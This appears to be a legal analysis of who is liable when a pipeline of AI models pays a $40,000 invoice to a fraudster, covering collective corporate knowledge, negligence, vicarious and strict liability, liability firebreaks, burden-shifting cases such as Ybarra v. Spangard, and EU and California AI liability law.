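Suppose a law made it an offence to knowingly send a client's money to an unconfirmed account. If A and B were employees, the company would know both facts under the First Circuit's rule, even though neither employee knew both. If C had seen A's note, the rule would not be needed, because C alone would have had both facts. A record of what C saw would therefore show how much the case depended on this doctrine.

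The court referred to employees, and a model is not an employee. But A's note is a company record. If a clerk had written the same note in a supplier's file and then resigned, a court could ask whether anyone at the company had a duty to read the file before paying. It could ask the same about A's note without deciding whether A "knew" anything.

The bank was guilty only if it had acted wilfully as well as knowingly. The jury could find wilfulness if an employee had deliberately failed to file a report or if the bank had shown "flagrant organizational indifference" to its duties. To judge indifference, the jurors were to consider whether the bank had told its employees about the law, checked whether they obeyed it and responded to new information.

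In the invoice example, a company might be flagrantly indifferent if it learned from tests that its summaries lost warnings and did nothing, but it would not be if it had tested carefully and missed the problem. The test records would matter more to this question than a ranking of the models by how badly they performed.

### Why innocent minds do not add up to a guilty one

Suppose that after the payment, model B writes to the client, "We paid only confirmed accounts this month." A's note shows that this is false. The company may have to compensate the client for carelessness, but it is harder to say that the company lied.

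Knowledge and action were similarly divided in the English case *Armstrong v Strain* (1952). An agent unknowingly made a false statement about a property, and the owner, who knew the facts, did not know what the agent was saying. The judge Patrick Devlin, whom the Law Commission quotes, remarked that two innocent minds do not add up to a dishonest one.

In an example from the Law Commission, a company's head of customer relations knows that a customer will not pay a large debt. The finance director knows that the company cannot survive without this payment. The chair, who knows neither fact, announces that the company is in good health. We could say that the company as a whole "knew" the announcement was false, but it is doubtful that the company intended to deceive anyone.

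American courts have set similar limits. In *United States v. LBS Bank-New York* (1990), a federal trial court accepted that a company's knowledge could be the sum of its employees' knowledge, but held that specific intent could not be added up this way. In *Southland Securities v. INSpire Insurance Solutions* (2004), a case about whether a company had misled investors, the Fifth Circuit looked at the state of mind of the officials who made or approved the statements and declined to pool what everybody at the company knew.

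The D.C. Circuit went further in *United States v. Science Applications International Corp.* (2010). The company had certified to the US nuclear regulator that it had no conflicts of interest. The trial judge's instructions allowed the jury to combine what different employees knew, so the company could be liable for a knowingly false claim even if no single employee knew about both the conflict and the certification. The appeals court set aside that part of the verdict. It considered pooled knowledge too loose a basis for liability under a law that punishes knowing falsehoods with triple damages.

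So the doctrine is useful where the law requires only that a company had certain information, but weak where the law requires dishonesty or a purpose. For B's false letter, the client would do better to claim negligence.

Negligence is different because it consists of a failure to take care, which may involve no state of mind. The Law Commission therefore thinks that a company can be negligent precisely because nobody had the job of preventing the harm, even if no individual was negligent. It cites a Canadian example in which a factory has three safety systems and three employees each turn one off, each believing that the other two will give enough protection. The company has then left the factory unprotected, although no single employee has done so.

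Under Canada's Criminal Code, a prosecutor may combine the acts of the three employees. The prosecutor must also show that the senior officer responsible for safety, or the senior officers together, fell well below the standard of care that would have prevented the harm. The finance director's carelessness about safety is not enough if safety was someone else's job.

The invoice pipeline resembles this factory. The summariser dropped a warning because its design assumed that later models could manage without it. B prepared the payment because C would check it, and C approved what B had prepared. The senior officer in the example corresponds to whoever ran accounts and set no rule requiring confirmation.

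Australia's Code also allows courts to consider a company's conduct as a whole when they judge negligence. Evidence of negligence under the Code includes inadequate supervision and a lack of adequate systems for passing information to the people who need it. A summariser that drops doubts about bank details is a good example of an inadequate information system.

### Criticism of collective knowledge

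Thomas Hagemann and Joseph Grinstein argued in *The Mythology of Aggregate Corporate Knowledge* (1997) that courts and commentators had overstated the importance of the Bank of New England case. The facts of the case support them. A teller testified that a head teller knew the withdrawals were reportable and once chose not to file because McDonough was "a good customer." The bank had also sent its branches a memo about multiple transactions. The prosecutors therefore had evidence that individuals knew all the relevant facts, and the court never had to decide a case in which nobody did.

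Another objection is that large organisations always "know" a great deal that nobody could have put together in time. The problem is more serious for a pipeline, which may save millions of notes, some of them contradictory. If one note reads "confirmed" and another reads "not confirmed", we cannot tell what the company knows just by combining them.

Software, however, can compare two records much more easily than employees in different departments can compare what they remember. The company could have made its pipeline search for open doubts about an account before every payment. The tool call checks that Nian and colleagues tested took about 8 milliseconds. A company that had both facts in one database therefore has a much weaker excuse for failing to connect them than a bank with thousands of staff may have had in 1984.

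The collective knowledge doctrine can also discourage careful records. If model A had never written down its doubt, a court would have had nothing to add to B's information, and the company would have looked more innocent. Courts can reduce this problem by asking what the company *should* have known. A company that paid a changed account without recording whether anyone had confirmed the change would then gain nothing from the missing record.

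### Whose knowledge counts when software makes a contract

The Singapore Court of Appeal took a much narrower view of knowledge in *Quoine v B2C2* (2020). B2C2 used software to trade on Quoine's cryptocurrency exchange. In April 2017, a fault at Quoine cut the exchange off from outside market prices. B2C2's program then sold ether at about 10 bitcoin per ether, roughly 250 times the market price. Quoine cancelled the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

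A contract can be invalid if one side made a serious mistake about its terms and the other side knew. No human at B2C2 knew about these trades when they happened, so the court had to decide whose knowledge mattered. The majority considered what the programmer knew from the time he wrote the program until the trades took place. He had set the price of 10 bitcoin as a safeguard in case market data was missing and had not expected anyone to trade at that price by mistake, so B2C2 won.

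Lord Mance disagreed. He would have asked what an honest and reasonable trader would have thought on learning the circumstances. Such a trader would have seen at once that something had gone badly wrong.

Suppose a typing error leads a genuine supplier to offer the company $40,000 of equipment for $400. Model A notes "price looks like a mistake", but the summary omits this, and model B accepts the offer. If only the programmer's knowledge counts, the company did not know about the mistake, and the supplier may be bound by the price. If we add up the information in the pipeline, the company did know. Lord Mance's test would probably give the same result as adding up the information, even without A's note, since any reasonable buyer would question the price.

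The majority's reasoning depended on the program being *deterministic*, meaning that the same input always produces the same output. The programmer of such a system decides in advance what it will do. The developer who connected A to B made no such decision about this supplier or this price, and the models can respond differently to the same text. A court could therefore distinguish *Quoine* from a case about language models, but it would still have to choose whose knowledge to use instead.

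### Whether a model is enough like an employee

Models differ from employees in ways that matter to these rules. A model has no legal personality, so nobody can sue it, and it has no employment contract or money. It also has no *scope of employment*, the range of activities that count as an employee's work rather than private activity, although permissions and instructions can define a model's work in a similar way. If B was allowed to prepare payments up to $50,000, the $40,000 payment was plainly within its assigned work.

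The reasons for vicarious liability apply to models fairly well. The company benefits from the work, chooses which models do it and can limit what they do. If it has to pay for their mistakes, it has a reason to supervise them. This last argument for liability may be stronger for models than for employees, who already have something to lose if they are careless.

*AI Entities as AI Agents* (Lior, 2020) uses such reasons to argue that people should answer for their AI systems as principals answer for agents. An AI system is *judgment-proof*, meaning that a victim who won a case against it would collect nothing. The human principal is also in the best position to prevent accidents, insure against them and decide how much to use the system. Lior argues that the other common comparisons, such as treating AI as a product or an animal, lead back to the same arrangement of a principal, an agent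 and a victim.

Lior proposes *strict liability*, under which the principal pays even after taking reasonable care. This affects how much a company uses AI. Suppose a carefully built pipeline handles 10,000 large payments a year and still sends one in 5,000 to a fraudster. At $40,000 each, clients lose $80,000 a year. If the company pays only for carelessness, it can ignore this loss when it decides whether to use the pipeline. Under strict liability it pays the $80,000, so it will use the pipeline only if the savings are larger.

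O'Keefe (2025), in *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?*, identifies a gap in such proposals. Respondeat superior makes an employer liable only if the employee has committed a *tort*, meaning a civil wrong such as negligence. The law currently places no duties on AI systems, so B cannot breach one. O'Keefe proposes giving AI agents real legal duties, without necessarily giving them rights. An alternative is to ask whether a human who did the same thing would have broken the law. That test would work for B's payment, but O'Keefe doubts it will work when agents do things no human could, such as copying themselves or dealing with hundreds of people at once.

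Lior could reply that strict liability does not require the agent to have committed a tort. But then the comparison with employees would support the proposal less, and the case for it would rest mainly on prevention and insurance.

The legal scholar Mihailis Diamantis develops the comparison differently in *Employed Algorithms* (2023). He proposes that the law treat an algorithm as a company's employee if the company has substantial control over it and benefits substantially from it. Victims and prosecutors could then use the existing rules about employees. This would remove an incentive to automate jobs just to escape liability. The company in the invoice example clearly meets both conditions.

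Handoffs complicate the proposal. If A and B count as two employed algorithms, a court again has to decide whether it may combine their knowledge. If the whole pipeline counts as one, it had both facts and there is nothing to combine. A company's liability for a knowing offence could therefore depend on how a court counted its algorithms, which is the problem that Arbel and colleagues want algorithmic corporations to solve. The proposal works better for negligence, because whether a pipeline was careless doesn't depend on how many algorithms it contains.

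In *The Law of AI Is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024), Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin argue that the law should judge AI by objective standards and hold the people and companies that use it responsible. This avoids the question of what the software knew. A court could treat the foreseeable results of an AI system's behaviour as intended, or ask whether its users took reasonable care to reduce the risk. Ayres and Balkin also argue that replacing a human agent with software should not reduce a company's duty of care.

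In the invoice example, an objective standard leads quickly to the missing phone call. The main drawback is that such standards blur the distinction between deliberate wrongdoing and carelessness, which the law normally values. A company that sets up a pipeline to cheat its clients is worse than one that fails to notice a lost warning, even if both pipelines produce the same false letter. Courts would still need evidence about the people in charge to tell the two apart. They would also have to decide whether "reasonable" means what a careful clerk would do or what a well-built pipeline could do, since a pipeline could check every payment against every earlier one.

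### Which rules need to know which model erred

The table shows what the client or a prosecutor would have to prove against the company under each rule.

| Rule | Need to identify the model that erred? | What they have to prove instead or as well |
|---|---|---|
| Vicarious liability, extended to models | No, if at least one must have been at fault | That the conduct would be a wrong if a person did it |
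| Directing mind or senior manager | No | That a person of sufficient rank committed the offence |
| Corporate culture | No | A practice that encouraged or tolerated the offence |
| Collective knowledge | No | That the company had each piece of information, plus any intention the law requires |
| Negligence by the company itself | No | That the company failed to take reasonable care and this caused the loss |
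| Programmer's knowledge, as in *Quoine* | Yes, at least which program made the contract | What its programmer knew |
| Lior's strict liability | No | That the company's AI system caused the loss |

Most of the rules therefore don't require an answer to the question that failure attribution tries to settle. Negligence by the company itself is the most useful rule for the client under existing law, because it requires neither a guilty manager nor a model that counts as an employee. The client would point to the changed account, the size of the payment and the lack of a phone call.

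Identifying the model matters more when a claim, such as deceit, depends on what one participant knew. To argue that B's letter was a lie, the client would have to produce evidence that a person behind it knew it was false, or persuade a court to accept a model's information in place of a person's knowledge. In the second case, it would matter a great deal whether the letter came from A, which had the doubt, or from B, which did not.

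It also matters after the company has paid, because an employer that compensates a victim may want to recover the money from whoever made the mistake. The company cannot recover anything from a model, and in this version of the example it built the pipeline itself, so it has no vendor to pursue. If it had bought the summariser from one firm and rented B from another, it would need to show which firm had supplied the faulty part.

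## Dividing responsibility between operator, orchestration layer and provider

Suppose four firms were involved in the invoice example. One developed model A, another developed model B, and a third sold the orchestration software that wrote the summary. The fourth, the operator, used all of this to pay bills. (We leave out model C's provider because its position is much the same as that of model B's.) The $40,000 again belonged to a client of the operator. The client wants the money back, and each firm can blame the other three.

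### The case for and against each firm

The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that a loss should often fall on the *cheapest cost avoider*, the party that could have prevented it at the lowest cost. The operator is the obvious candidate because it could probably have exposed the fraud with a $10 phone call. It also decided that models would pay bills, and it earned fees from the service. The client has a contract with the operator and knows where to find it, and the operator can spread occasional losses over all its clients through its fees.

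But the operator can't see how the vendor's summariser works or how a provider trained its model. The vendor and the provider know these things, but they have less reason to improve them if the operator always bears the loss. Suppose a fault in the summariser costs each of the vendor's 1,000 customers an average of $200 a year, and the vendor could fix it for $50,000. No customer would spend $50,000 to save $200 a year, although the fix would save all the customers together $200,000 a year. The vendor might fix the fault to keep its customers, but only if they find out what caused their losses.

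The vendor also sees failures across many customers and can fix them for everyone at once, which is a strong reason to hold it responsible for the summariser's design. Its responsibility for the settings is less clear. If its software limited summaries to 30 words by default, and the manual didn't mention that short summaries leave out doubts, the vendor made the important choice. The operator made that choice if it picked 30 words to save money when the vendor had recommended 200 for payments. Default settings matter particularly because many customers never change them.

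The vendor's best defence is that it sold general-purpose software and might not know whether a customer uses the summariser for lunch orders or for payments. That is a good reason to expect the operator to set the confirmation rule, but it doesn't excuse a vendor that knew how often its summaries left out warnings and didn't disclose it.

A's provider has the best defence of the four firms, since A's note was accurate. B's provider is more exposed, because better training on fraud would have reached every pipeline that uses B. It may also have the most money. But it did not choose what B received, and it can't test B with every other model and summariser. Khraishi and colleagues needed 72 combinations to test nine models, even without a summariser.

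B's provider also earns very little from each payment. Suppose it gets 10 cents for B's part in a payment, and one payment in 5,000 leads to a $40,000 loss. If the provider had to cover every loss, it would expect to pay $8 per payment, 80 times what it earns. It would have to raise its price or forbid customers to use B for payments. A higher price would at least show customers what it costs to use B without other checks. But careful customers would then help cover the losses of careless ones, unless the provider could tell them apart.

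An insurer may be better at telling careful operators from careless ones. For example, it could charge less to an operator that confirms every new account by telephone. Insuring B's provider is harder because every copy of B shares the same flaws, so an insurer might get thousands of claims in a week.

### Naming who must watch the structure

These arguments assign responsibility after a loss. Thompson proposes that organisations also decide in advance who must monitor and repair the structure in which people work. He calls this *design responsibility*. He would still investigate past failures to separate structural faults from individual mistakes. But blaming the original designers is often difficult, because some may have left and those who knew about a defect may not have been the people with the power to fix it. In the invoice example, the vendor may know that its summaries leave out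 doubts but can't set the payment rules, and the operator who can set them may not know about the omissions.

Thompson would therefore appoint particular people as overseers. If they neglect the job and something goes wrong, we know whom to blame, even if many others contributed to the loss. Overseers should be independent, so that nobody can pressure them, and they should know the organisation well. These requirements can conflict. The engineer who built the summariser understands it best, but may be reluctant to report that it needs replacing. An outside auditor would report the problem more freely but might not notice it.

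This is how the firms could apply the idea to the invoice example:

| Part of the structure | Overseer | What they watch | What they can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of models | The operator's head of payment systems | Whether every permitted substitute still holds doubtful invoices | Remove a model or turn off automatic switching |
| Summaries | A named engineer at the vendor | How often warnings survive in test summaries | Change the summariser and warn customers |
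| Checks | The operator's internal auditor | Whether C and the staff catch planted false invoices | Stop payments to changed accounts |
| Links between the firms | One person named in all the contracts | Whether a change at one firm causes errors at another | Demand notice of changes and call a joint review |

Someone needs to oversee the links between the firms, because each firm could do its own job well and still miss a problem between them. If a provider plans to retire a model, someone has to test the replacement with the vendor's summaries and needs enough notice to do so. The operator can secure that notice only by contract.

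Thompson admits that design responsibility adds to the number of people involved, although their jobs are more precise. It can also create scapegoats. If the operator gives a junior employee the title "AI payments lead" but no power to stop the pipeline, that employee could not have acted differently and does not deserve the blame. Naming overseers also doesn't settle who compensates the client for the lost $40,000, since all of them may have done their jobs properly.

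### Accept liability or stop and ask

A proposal from Google DeepMind deals more directly with the money. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, consider chains in which a person gives a task to one AI agent, which gives part of it to another, and so on. The person can't reasonably check every agent in the chain. Tomašev and colleagues therefore suggest *liability firebreaks*, points fixed in advance by contract where an agent must do one of two things:

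1. Accept full liability for everything that happens downstream, which in effect insures the user.
2. Stop and ask the person for renewed authority.

Firebreaks would be stricter for actions that are hard to undo, such as financial trades.

Suppose the operator's contract with the vendor puts a firebreak before every payment to a changed account. Suppose also that one change of bank details in 200 is fraudulent, that a $10 phone call always exposes the fraud, and that the vendor pays for any calls it requests. Accepting liability for a $40,000 payment would cost the vendor an average of $200, so it should ask for a call. For a $400 payment the average cost would be only $2, so it should accept liability. The two options cost the same at

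$10 ÷ (1/200) = $2,000

A firebreak could therefore identify which payments need a person's attention, without anyone later having to work out which model made the mistake. But if asking for a person's review cost the vendor nothing, it would ask about every payment. Employees who get too many requests may start approving them without looking, which Tomašev and colleagues call alarm fatigue.

An agent has no money, so a firm has to accept liability on its behalf. Tomašev and colleagues would let each party claim compensation from the one it hired. The client would claim from the operator, the operator from the vendor, and the vendor from B's provider if their contract allowed it. No firm could escape liability to its customer by blaming a subcontractor.

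This chain suits delegation better than handoffs. An agent that delegates part of a task can still check the result. Model A had stopped working by the time B prepared the payment, and A had not chosen B, so it would make little sense for A's provider to accept liability for everything B did. The firm that controls the switch, whether vendor or operator, is a better choice.

That firm also has to be able to pay. A vendor with $5,000 in the bank could readily accept liability for every payment, because it couldn't cover a large loss anyway. Tomašev and colleagues propose requiring agents to post a bond before starting tasks whose results are hard to verify. The operator could require a bond for payments too, or require the vendor to have insurance.

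Stopping to ask is a weak safeguard if the employee sees only "New bank details received. Pay $40,000?", because they then know no more than B did. Tomašev and colleagues warn against creating a *moral crumple zone*, Madeleine Clare Elish's term for when people take the blame for a system they don't really control. To avoid this, the request should include A's original note and list any open doubts.

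### Allocating responsibility by risk or by role

In *Delegation Rights*, Zhang and Xu (2026) study AI agents that act inside a user's account on someone else's platform. They suggest that each risk should fall on the party best placed to prevent, monitor or control it. In the invoice example, the operator is the account holder and the bank is the platform. The vendor is probably the "agent provider", since it supplied the software that acts in the account.

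Under one proposed allocation, the agent provider is responsible for unsafe automation under its control, missing logs and actions beyond the agent's authority. The platform is responsible for carelessness about basic security, among other things. If an independent body certifies agents as safe, it is responsible for grossly negligent reviews. The account holder is responsible mainly for deliberate misuse and for knowingly overriding warnings.

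A company that never thought of a confirmation rule has done neither of these, so most of the loss would fall on the vendor. That seems too generous to an operator that neglected such a basic precaution. But Zhang and Xu would also require extra confirmation before irreversible transfers, so a pipeline that met their standards would already have had the rule. They acknowledge that their economic model doesn't produce a unique liability rule. They support the allocation with a general principle about control, which others could apply differently.

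Reid and colleagues instead ask how far one organisation's authority extends. They treat a company and the AI vendor that runs its model as jointly deploying one agent. On this view, the operator would probably still govern the invoice pipeline, although other firms supplied its parts, and would be responsible for putting controls in place. Organisations that each run their own agents in a shared system need an agreement on how to divide liability and settle disputes. Each should also sign the records of what its own agents did, because otherwise nobody may be able to join the logs from different firms.

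Reid and colleagues recommend attaching accountability to roles assigned in advance, such as the owner of a system or the person who approves an action. Accountability then doesn't depend entirely on finding one decisive culprit afterwards. Their recommendation is close to Thompson's proposal but leaves the financial terms to the firms.

Those terms will often favor the party with more bargaining power. A small operator usually has to accept a large provider's standard contract, which may exclude most losses. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) cites JPMorgan, which leaves losses caused by its AI agent with the client. Firms can divide a loss this way even if the division gives none of them a reason to prevent the loss.

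### When nobody can prove which firm erred

The client may also want to sue firms it has no contract with, especially if the operator is bankrupt. The client would normally have to prove whose mistake caused the loss, but the Supreme Court of California relaxed this requirement in two cases.

In *Ybarra v. Spangard* (1944), a man woke from an appendix operation with a pain in his shoulder and later could not lift or rotate his arm properly. He had been unconscious, so he could not say which of the doctors or nurses had injured him. The court held that everyone who had been in charge of him, or of the equipment that might have caused the injury, had to explain what they had done. At the retrial, the trial court found against the doctors and nurses who testified, even though they said they had seen nothing that could have caused the injury.

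In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), two hunters carelessly fired toward a third, and a pellet hit him in the eye. He could not prove whose gun it came from. The court required each shooter to prove that the pellet was not his, and neither could, so both were liable.

Both hunters in *Summers* had been careless, although only one had hit the man's eye. Some of the doctors and nurses in *Ybarra* may have done nothing wrong. In the invoice example, suppose no record survives of the text B received, so nobody knows whether the summary left out the warning or B ignored it. If the client can show that the vendor never tested its summaries and that B's provider knew B often ignored warnings, the case resembles *Summers*. If the client can't show that both were careless, it would have to rely on *Ybarra*.

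*Ybarra* would be difficult to apply here. The doctors and nurses in that case were all caring for the same patient, but B's provider may never have heard of the client. *Ybarra* also requires an injury of a kind that doesn't ordinarily happen unless someone is careless. Suppose 1 payment in 20 goes through a careless pipeline, and careless pipelines send 1 payment in 500 to a fraudster while careful ones send 1 in 5,000. Out of 100,000 payments, careless pipelines would send 10 to fraudsters and careful ones 19. A payment to a fraudster would then be weak evidence of carelessness, since about two-thirds of them would come from careful pipelines.

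An operator that lost its own money would have an even weaker claim to the *Ybarra* rule than the client. Unlike the unconscious patient in that case, the operator chose its suppliers and could have saved a copy of what B received.

Both cases also involved physical injuries. Courts in the US and England are more reluctant to award damages for carelessness that causes only financial loss, particularly when the parties have no contract. The client might therefore lose a claim against the vendor or B's provider even if it did not have to prove which of them caused the loss.

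If more than one firm is liable, the type of liability determines how much the client can collect from each. Under *several liability*, each firm pays only its own share. Under *joint and several liability*, the client can collect the full amount from any of them, and a firm that pays more than its share can claim *contribution* from the others. Suppose a court assigns 50% of the loss to the operator, 30% to the vendor and 20% to B's provider, but the vendor is bankrupt. Suppose also, as in the table, that the client collects everything it can from B's provider, which then gets the operator's share back.

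| | Several liability | Joint and several liability |
|---|---|---|
| Client receives | $28,000 | $40,000 |
| Operator pays in the end | $20,000 | $20,000 |
| B's provider pays in the end | $8,000 | $20,000 |
| Vendor pays | $0 | $0 |

Some courts would divide the vendor's missing $12,000 between the two remaining firms. Either way, joint liability moves the risk of a bankruptcy from the client to the firms. This is fair to the client, who had no say in choosing the vendor, but B's provider may have had no say either. If providers often had to pay for bankrupt vendors, they might insist that vendors have insurance, which would help clients. They might also refuse to deal with small vendors.

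### Would a shifted burden of proof produce better records?

One argument for the *Ybarra* rule is that it encourages people who know what happened to speak up. The retrial is poor evidence for this, since nobody spoke up then. A similar rule might have more effect on software firms, because they decide before any dispute what their systems will save.

Suppose a vendor is at fault in half of its disputes, each dispute is about $40,000, and complete records would always show whether it was at fault. This is what an average dispute would cost the vendor:

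| | No records | Complete records |
|---|---|---|
| The client must prove that the vendor was at fault | $0 | $20,000 |
| The vendor must prove that it was not at fault | $40,000 | $20,000 |

Under the ordinary rule, complete records cost the vendor $20,000 per dispute, so it has a reason to keep as few records as possible. If the burden shifts, complete records would save the vendor $20,000 per dispute, so a vendor with one dispute a year would gain from any logging system that cost less than $20,000 a year.

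The incentive to keep records is weaker for firms that are often at fault. A vendor that is always at fault would pay $40,000 with or without records. Firms might also keep the records that help them and delete the rest, such as tests in which summaries lost warnings. To discourage this, a court could shift the burden of proof only onto firms that failed to keep the records a careful firm would have kept. The practical effect is uncertain because the argument rests on incentives, not evidence from real firms.

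Lawmakers could also require the records directly. On the Berkeley Technology Law Journal's blog, Srinivasan proposes mandatory logs of every handoff between agents, showing which agent acted, who developed it, what instructions it received and what it produced. Srinivasan also suggests that the law might presume the orchestrating agent's developer is primarily responsible unless that developer proves otherwise. In the invoice example, the presumption would be unfair to the vendor if the operator had chosen the 30-word limit. But the vendor could defend itself with a record of who changed the setting, so the presumption would give the vendor a reason to keep one.

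### What current law provides

The EU has adopted a limited form of burden-shifting for defective products. EU countries have until December 9, 2026 to write *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) into national law. According to a correction from May 2026, the directive applies to products placed on the market or put into service after December 8, 2026, and the old rules still apply to earlier products. The directive explicitly counts software as a product. Victims have to prove that a product was defective and that the defect caused their injury, but not that anyone was careless.

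Suppose a summary dropped the words "not yet confirmed" from a note about a drug dose, and the mistake injured a patient. The directive would let the patient claim from the company that made the finished system, and also from B's provider if B was a defective component that made the whole system defective. The two firms would be jointly and severally liable and could not use a contract to exclude the patient's claim. A third party's contribution to the injury would not reduce what the two firms owed the patient. B's provider would escape liability if it proved that the defect came from the design of the system around B, such as a bad summariser.

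Switching models could make another firm liable. Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control, and then supplies it or puts it into service, counts as its manufacturer. Replacing model A with model B might count as a substantial modification if the change affected how the system performed, made it more dangerous, and was not covered by the original manufacturer's risk assessment.

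The directive also helps victims get evidence. If a claim is plausible, a court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence. If the defendant fails to comply, the court will presume that the product was defective, although the defendant can rebut this. But the duty covers only evidence "at the defendant's disposal". A firm that never saved what B received has nothing to disclose, so it may avoid this presumption, unlike a firm that withholds its logs. The patient could then rely on another rule, which allows a court to presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the patient shows that the defect or link is likely.

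None of this would recover the $40,000. The directive covers death, injury, and certain damage to people's property and data. As ActuIA points out, a company that sells an agent under its own brand is liable without fault for harm to people, but not for lost money.

A separate EU proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have made it easier to prove that carelessness caused a loss, but the European Commission withdrew it in 2025. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) describes renewed calls for such a law. *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that EU lawmakers were still divided over the idea in October 2026.

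The EU AI Act also places duties on firms along the supply chain, though it doesn't give victims a right to compensation. The Commission and national authorities began enforcing the Act on August 2, 2026, according to EUbusiness' *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (2026). Article 53 requires providers of general-purpose models to tell the firms that build on them what the models can and can't do, with an exception for many open-source models. This information could affect who is to blame for a bad payment. If B's provider had warned that B often ignores signs of fraud, the operator would find it harder to claim it didn't know.

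For high-risk systems, Article 25 also requires the provider of the whole system and the suppliers of its parts to agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs. A company that puts its own name on a high-risk system or substantially modifies it can take over the provider's duties. The EU has postponed both Article 25 and the Act's logging duties, and probably neither would apply to an ordinary payment pipeline.

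Since January 1, 2026, California's *Civil Code section 1714.46*, added by AB 316, has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. They can still present evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of others. In the invoice example, B's provider could not defend itself by arguing that B had acted on its own, but it could argue that a bad summary caused B's error or that the operator should have had a confirmation rule.

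AB 316 appears to bar every company involved from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously, though Srinivasan objects that it doesn't specify which company loses that defense when several companies' systems interact. The bigger limitation is that AB 316 doesn't determine how to divide the loss. It may also allow a similar defense, since a provider can still argue that nobody could have foreseen what its model did.

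California sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026, over the company's safeguards, monitoring and public statements, although the suit arose from an attack that involved about 700 agents (Xinhua, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures*). The state calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). OpenAI replied that the suit appears to single it out for a challenge that every major AI lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

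### Three schemes applied to the invoice example

The table shows who would be responsible, in each of the five senses, under three schemes. It assumes that the vendor's default settings produced the short summary. The schemes can be combined. For example, the operator could repay the client first, then rely on a firebreak in its contract with the vendor to recover the money.

| Sense of "responsible" | Operator pays first, with named overseers | Liability firebreak before payments to changed accounts | Joint liability with a shifted burden of proof |
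|---|---|---|---|
| Who caused the loss? | The summariser, B, C and the operator's missing rule | The same, plus any employee who approved the payment when asked | The same if the records show it; otherwise the court presumes that each firm was a cause unless it proves otherwise |
| Who is blameworthy? | The operator's managers, for neglecting a basic precaution; the vendor's staff, if they knew that summaries lost warnings; any overseer who neglected the job | The same managers and staff; accepting liability does not make a firm blameworthy | The same managers and staff; failing to disprove fault does not make a firm blameworthy |
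| Who owes an explanation? | The operator, with help from each overseer | The vendor if it accepted liability; the operator if its employee renewed the authority | Every firm the client sues |
| Who is liable to pay? | The operator, which may have a claim against the vendor | The operator repays the client, then recovers the money from the vendor if the vendor accepted liability | Any liable firm can have to pay in full, then claim contribution from the others |
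| Who must prevent it next time? | The named overseers | The vendor, which decides when to stop and ask, and the operator, which has to answer properly | Each firm for its own part, with nobody in charge of the links between them unless the firms appoint someone |
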